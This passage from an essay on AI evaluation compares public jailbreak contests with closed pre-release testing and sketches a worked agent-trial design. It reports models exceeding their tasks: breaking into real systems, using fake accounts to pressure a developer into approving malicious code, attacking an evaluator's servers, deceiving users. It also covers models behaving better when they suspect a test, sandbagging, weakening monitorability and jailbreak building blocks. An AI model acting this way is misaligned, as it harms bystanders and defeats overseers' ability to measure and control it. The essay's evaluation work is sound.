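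The lowest rate is slightly below Claude Opus 4.5's 0.5% in the earlier contest, and the highest is above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.5%. These results don't establish a trend, because the contests used different models and tasks. Even with the same tasks, the success rate would fall if the best attackers stopped entering, and it might rise if only the beginners left. Gray Swan could check for this by entering one unchanged older model in every contest, on some of the same scenarios. Any fall in that model's rate would have to come from a change in the attackers, since the model would be the same.

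## Can public adversarial trials complement closed evaluations?

Participants in public contests usually attack models that companies have already released. If they find a serious fault, customers may have been exposed to it for months. Closed evaluators can start before release, and they can examine material that no company would share with several hundred members of the public.

### What insiders can reach

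The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests some models before release, and some without the safeguards that customers get. In August 2026 it reported on a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5, the more restricted sister model of Claude Fable 5, had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and it ran without the cyberattack safeguards on Anthropic's general-release models. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

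A contest scored on who retrieved the data would not have counted any of this. Letting thousands of people run a model in that state would also have put many more bystanders at risk. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI itself paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and added real-time monitoring. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October.

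Companies also hold records that nobody else can search. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a contractor's test set-up had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million, which flagged 9.2 million for closer review by Claude. The only other incident of similar severity was one from January that had come to light in August.

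The way Anthropic found that fourth incident supports outside scrutiny. Its first search missed a set of transcripts, which it noticed only while collecting material to share with METR. Insiders have the best access to the records, but they may search them more carefully when someone else is about to read them.

Some AI systems are never released to the public. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally. A public contest could test the products these companies sell, but it would not reveal what permissions their internal agents have or how closely anyone monitors them.

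### What outsiders have to take on trust

Anthropic publishes a redacted risk report and gives some outside reviewers a fuller version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the company's claim that catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those with aims their developer did not intend) was unlikely as of July 2026. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and less because of the company's safeguards and training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

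They had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding these examples, since describing what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But without them, even a member of the public who carefully read everything available would have trusted the monitoring too much.

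Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments.

A right of veto still makes favourable reviews less informative. If a company blocked every critical review, the public would see only praise and could not distinguish that company from one that had received no criticism. This review was critical, so readers can tell that Anthropic did not use its veto to block all criticism.

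METR had much more access for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the company's report. The public version described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and said a figure above two was plausible. These statements are consistent, but the public one didn't show how close the estimate was to two. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

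Better terms can at least show readers where the gaps are. In November METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In a review of Claude Opus 4.6 the previous March, METR (2026) had listed public and non-public evidence separately. Readers of such lists can see how much they are taking on trust, but they still can't judge the non-public evidence.

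### Which failures each method can find

Public trials and closed evaluations can both count ordinary task errors, such as a wrong total on an invoice. The developer has the better sample of tasks, because it knows what its customers ask for. Outsiders can set tasks that the developer has never seen and so could not have tuned its model to. An independent tester with a random sample of real requests would have both advantages, but would need the customers' consent.

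Public trials are most useful for testing whether a system can withstand attackers. Hundreds of people with different ideas have found attacks that an automated search missed. Public trials are not sufficient, though, since experts working outside Anthropic's bounty broke a system that the bounty's participants could not. A closed team can also attack the model and its filters separately. If the model fails as soon as the filters are off, they are the product's only protection, which a contest against the complete product would not reveal.

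Misbehaviour that the model starts itself is the hardest kind to find in a contest. Participants try to provoke the model, so they can seldom tell whether it would have done something harmful unprovoked. Finding such misbehaviour takes long runs of ordinary work and a person or program to read the logs. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report describes a cyber test that was impossible to solve because of a set-up mistake. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. AISI treats its counts of such cheating as lower bounds, because the program that looks for it may miss some cases.

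*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR's public record of such misbehavior, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone. This is good evidence that the problem exists outside the laboratory. But nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without incident over the same period, or how many incidents went unreported, so the list can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

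### Does evaluation awareness spoil public trials too?

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would in real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

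In the worst case, a model that suspects it is being tested could hide nearly all of its misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves on 5% of tasks, but only when it doesn't suspect a test, and it is suspicious in 96% of test runs, testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.2% of runs (4% of 5%). The rate in real use also depends on how often the model suspects a test there. If it does so in half of its real work, it will misbehave on 2.5% of customers' tasks, more than twelve times the rate testers measured.

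That is an upper limit on the damage, since a model may wonder whether it is being tested and still behave as usual. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, and XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is due to improved training or awareness of being evaluated. The natural check is to look only at the runs in which the model showed no suspicion, but if it shows suspicion in 96% of runs, a thousand runs would include only 40 of these. Even if the model behaved perfectly in all 40, its rate of misbehaviour when unsuspecting could still be as high as 7%.

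The figure also depends on the model writing down its suspicions. Evaluators and automated monitors read the reasoning text a model produces as it works, so a model that stopped mentioning tests would appear to have stopped noticing them. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

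A model may recognise that it is being tested in a public trial, just as in a closed evaluation. Public trials have announced dates and published rules, and their scenarios often involve invented companies and simulated tools. An agent with a web browser could even read the announcement. A public trial may well be easier to recognise than a closed test, and so less informative about misbehaviour that a model starts itself.

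If an attacker gets a model to leak a file, that is good evidence of a weakness even if the model suspected a test, because it might have leaked the file more readily had it believed the situation was real. A low attack success rate, however, may make the model look more secure than it is. Participants who win money for breaking the model also have a reason to make their attacks look like ordinary business, which can make the model less suspicious. Suspicion of a test affects ordinary errors least, because a model that tries to do a task well in a test will usually try to do it well for a customer. The exception is a model that deliberately underperforms to hide what it can do, which is a problem for tests of dangerous capabilities.

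### Letting more people in

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue for outside testing in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They compare AI with software security, where people who find a flaw have long had established ways to report it. They propose a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, along with rules of conduct for people who look for them. They also want developers to run disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of flaw and legally protect researchers who act in good faith, and they call for a shared system to pass each report to everyone it concerns.

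The contest results strongly support the last proposal. Attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 often worked unchanged on other companies' models, so a report sent only to Anthropic leaves those models exposed. But a reporting scheme doesn't record how much effort went into finding flaws, so a year without reports could mean that the model was sound or that nobody looked. A trial with a known amount of effort can help distinguish these cases.

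Outsiders may find something hazardous and publish it. Security researchers usually give the maker time to repair a fault before they describe it publicly, and that would work for many AI flaws. It works less well for an attack that affects several companies, one of which may be slow to act, and hardly at all for models that people have already downloaded. In those cases organisers can publish the number of successful attacks but withhold the text of the attacks. They can also set harmless tasks that trigger the same safeguards. Neither method replaces a specialist who checks whether a model's advice on making a weapon is correct, and that work should stay closed.

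Attempts are cheap to collect. The contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe drew 271,588 attempts with $40,000 in prizes, or about 15 cents each, not counting computing and staff. Careful judging costs more because someone has to establish what the agent did. That cost could be an obstacle for a small developer, and a reason to begin public trials with products that can do serious harm.

Publicity distorts trials in two ways. A company would like to enter only the contests it expects to do well in, while an organiser gets more attention from a dramatic failure. If organisers test models through ordinary customer accounts, companies can't avoid a bad result by staying away. However, a company's terms of use may forbid such testing, so the legal protection that Longpre and colleagues want would matter here.

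Sponsors who are also contestants are a harder problem. AISI and several leading AI companies sponsored the 2026 contest, and the organisers designed its scenarios with AISI and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are among the paper's authors. Google's model had the worst result, and none of the authors is listed as working for Google. This doesn't show that the sponsors gained an advantage, but readers can't rule it out. As a precaution, the organisers showed each participant the models under random names, so nobody could knowingly go easy on a sponsor. A future contest could also accept sponsors' money but keep the scenarios from them until it starts.

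### Arrangements in between

Many current schemes, such as Gray Swan's paid testing and OpenAI's private bounty, are partly open: they take only selected participants. Vetted participants can work on sensitive subjects or unreleased models that a company would not show to everyone. The public cannot see how much effort was involved, but a company could publish the number of participants, the hours they spent and how often they succeeded without revealing any attacks.

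Dziemian and colleagues shared different parts of their results with different groups. Each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, while AISI and CAISI, both government bodies, received everything. The public received the software for running the tests and 95 attacks on Alibaba's Qwen that had failed on every closed model. Outsiders can therefore repeat the method but not the main result. AISI and CAISI can check the published rates against the full data, which is considerably better than a company checking itself. However, both also helped run the contest, which weakens the arrangement.

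In July 2026, the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI published a ranking of safeguards, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks, such as a false claim of authority or a request hidden in code. They recombined these into 1,000 random attacks and 500 designed by experts, and ran the same attacks against four models. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five subjects, from chemical weapons to hacking.

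| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The failures are the most useful results. FAR.AI's "Minimal Standard" requires only defences that other developers already use, so a company whose model falls short can't claim that the problem is unsolved. The two clean results are weaker evidence. If the random attacks were a fair sample of the more than 100 million possible combinations, up to about 0.3% of them, or roughly 300,000, could still work on Claude Fable 5. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, which have broken many defences that scored well on fixed tests. They say that meeting the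 standard does not guarantee a secure model.

Publishing the ranking also shows criminals which model to try. But an attacker refused by one model will probably try others anyway, as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) notes, and some of the building blocks take about fifteen minutes to find with a search engine. FAR.AI withheld some attacks and gave the full transcripts privately to the affected companies. On balance, publishing the ranking seems right, because a determined attacker could learn it by trying all four models in an afternoon, while a customer or regulator probably could not.

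Buyers can also use the attack success rates on Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker to compare models from different companies. But Gray Swan runs the contests itself, and AI companies have put up prize money for some of them, so an outside check on the scoring would help.

Stanford University's AI Measurement Science group (AIMS) runs a different kind of contest, in which people compete to predict when AI systems will fail. An earlier round opened in April 2026, and AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Challenge is open* (2026) described its aim as inferring a model's results on new questions without running every model on every question. In the later round, from September to November, entrants submitted a program that received a question and a description of an AI system, and returned the probability that the system had answered correctly. The organisers checked the predictions against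 recorded answers that they had never released, according to AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*.

They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. If a system is right 90% of the time, a program that predicts 90% for every question scores 0.09 without distinguishing hard questions from easy ones. That score is the baseline, and only a program that scores lower has shown that it can predict which questions the system will get wrong.

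A good predictor would be very useful to a buyer, who mostly wants to know whether success on the test questions carries over to different work. The contest tests that directly, without requiring entrants to see the hidden answers. But it covers only right and wrong answers to benchmark questions when nobody is attacking the system, so a program trained on those records would have little basis for predicting failures caused by attacks.

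### A worked design for an agent trial

Suppose the organisers want to test an agent that handles email, calendars and invoices for small firms. They buy access through ordinary customer accounts, so they test the same model, tools and filters that customers use. In the 2026 contest, by contrast, vendors were asked to turn their filters off, and most models ran without extended reasoning. If the developer updates the agent halfway through, the organisers report results for the two versions separately.

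The organisers fix the rules before the trial, including what counts as a serious failure, which might be paying the wrong party, disclosing a confidential file, destroying records, or falsely claiming to have finished a job. They also fix the number of tasks and the grounds for excluding one, and no company may withdraw after seeing its results. The tasks stay secret at first, but the organisers publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the task file, a short code that would change if anyone altered a task. Once the file is public, anyone can use the code to check that it is the original.

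The main phase consists of 3,000 different tasks, adapted with permission from real firms' requests. The organisers rebuild them in accounts with plausible message histories, which should make the agent less likely to suspect a test. If the agent has no serious failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.1% on its serious failure rate, with 95% confidence. One failure would raise the limit to 0.16%, and two would raise it to 0.21%. An agent that fails seriously only once in 10,000 tasks still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in this phase, so the organisers should publish the failure count and the limit rather than only a pass or fail. They count minor errors separately, and 3,000 tasks are enough to measure a 10% error rate to within about one percentage point.

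An independent judge, paid from a common fund, reviews the logs without knowing which company's agent produced them. At 20 minutes a task, this takes 1,000 hours and is probably the largest expense. The judge will miss some failures, and the organisers can estimate how many by slipping in 50 made-up logs that each contain a failure. If the judge catches all 50, the share missed is probably below 6%, and the upper limit on the rate of serious failures rises only from 0.1% to about 0.106%. The limit doubles to about 0.2% if the judge catches only half.

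The attack phase comes afterwards, on separate accounts, and its results are not counted in the failure rate for ordinary tasks. Anyone may compete for prizes, but the organisers also pay several experts by the hour to ensure that capable people try, even if nobody claims a prize. Everyone logs their hours, attempts and tools. If 3,000 hours of work produced no serious failure, similar attackers would probably need at least 1,000 hours on average to cause one. This estimate assumes that each hour is an independent attempt, so it would be too optimistic if attackers kept repeating one idea.

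The developer then has 90 days to fix the failures. After that, the organisers publish every failure from both phases, along with the tasks, the judge's reasons and the logged effort. If describing a failure would be dangerous, they give the description only to a government institute but still include the failure in the public count. The next trial needs new tasks because developers will have studied the old ones.

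Even a perfect result would leave much unknown. It would apply only to small firms' office work and to the version tested, and an attack invented the following month could invalidate the second phase's result. Tasks that last an afternoon can't reveal damage that builds up over weeks, such as an agent gradually filling a company's records with small mistakes. An agent that recognised the accounts as artificial might have behaved well for that reason, and the organisers would need the developer's records of real use to find out. The trial's 3,000 tasks are also too few to find rare disasters. An agent that causes a disaster once in 100,000 tasks has a 97% chance of completing the main phase without causing one. If customers gave that agent a million tasks a day, it would cause about ten disasters a day.
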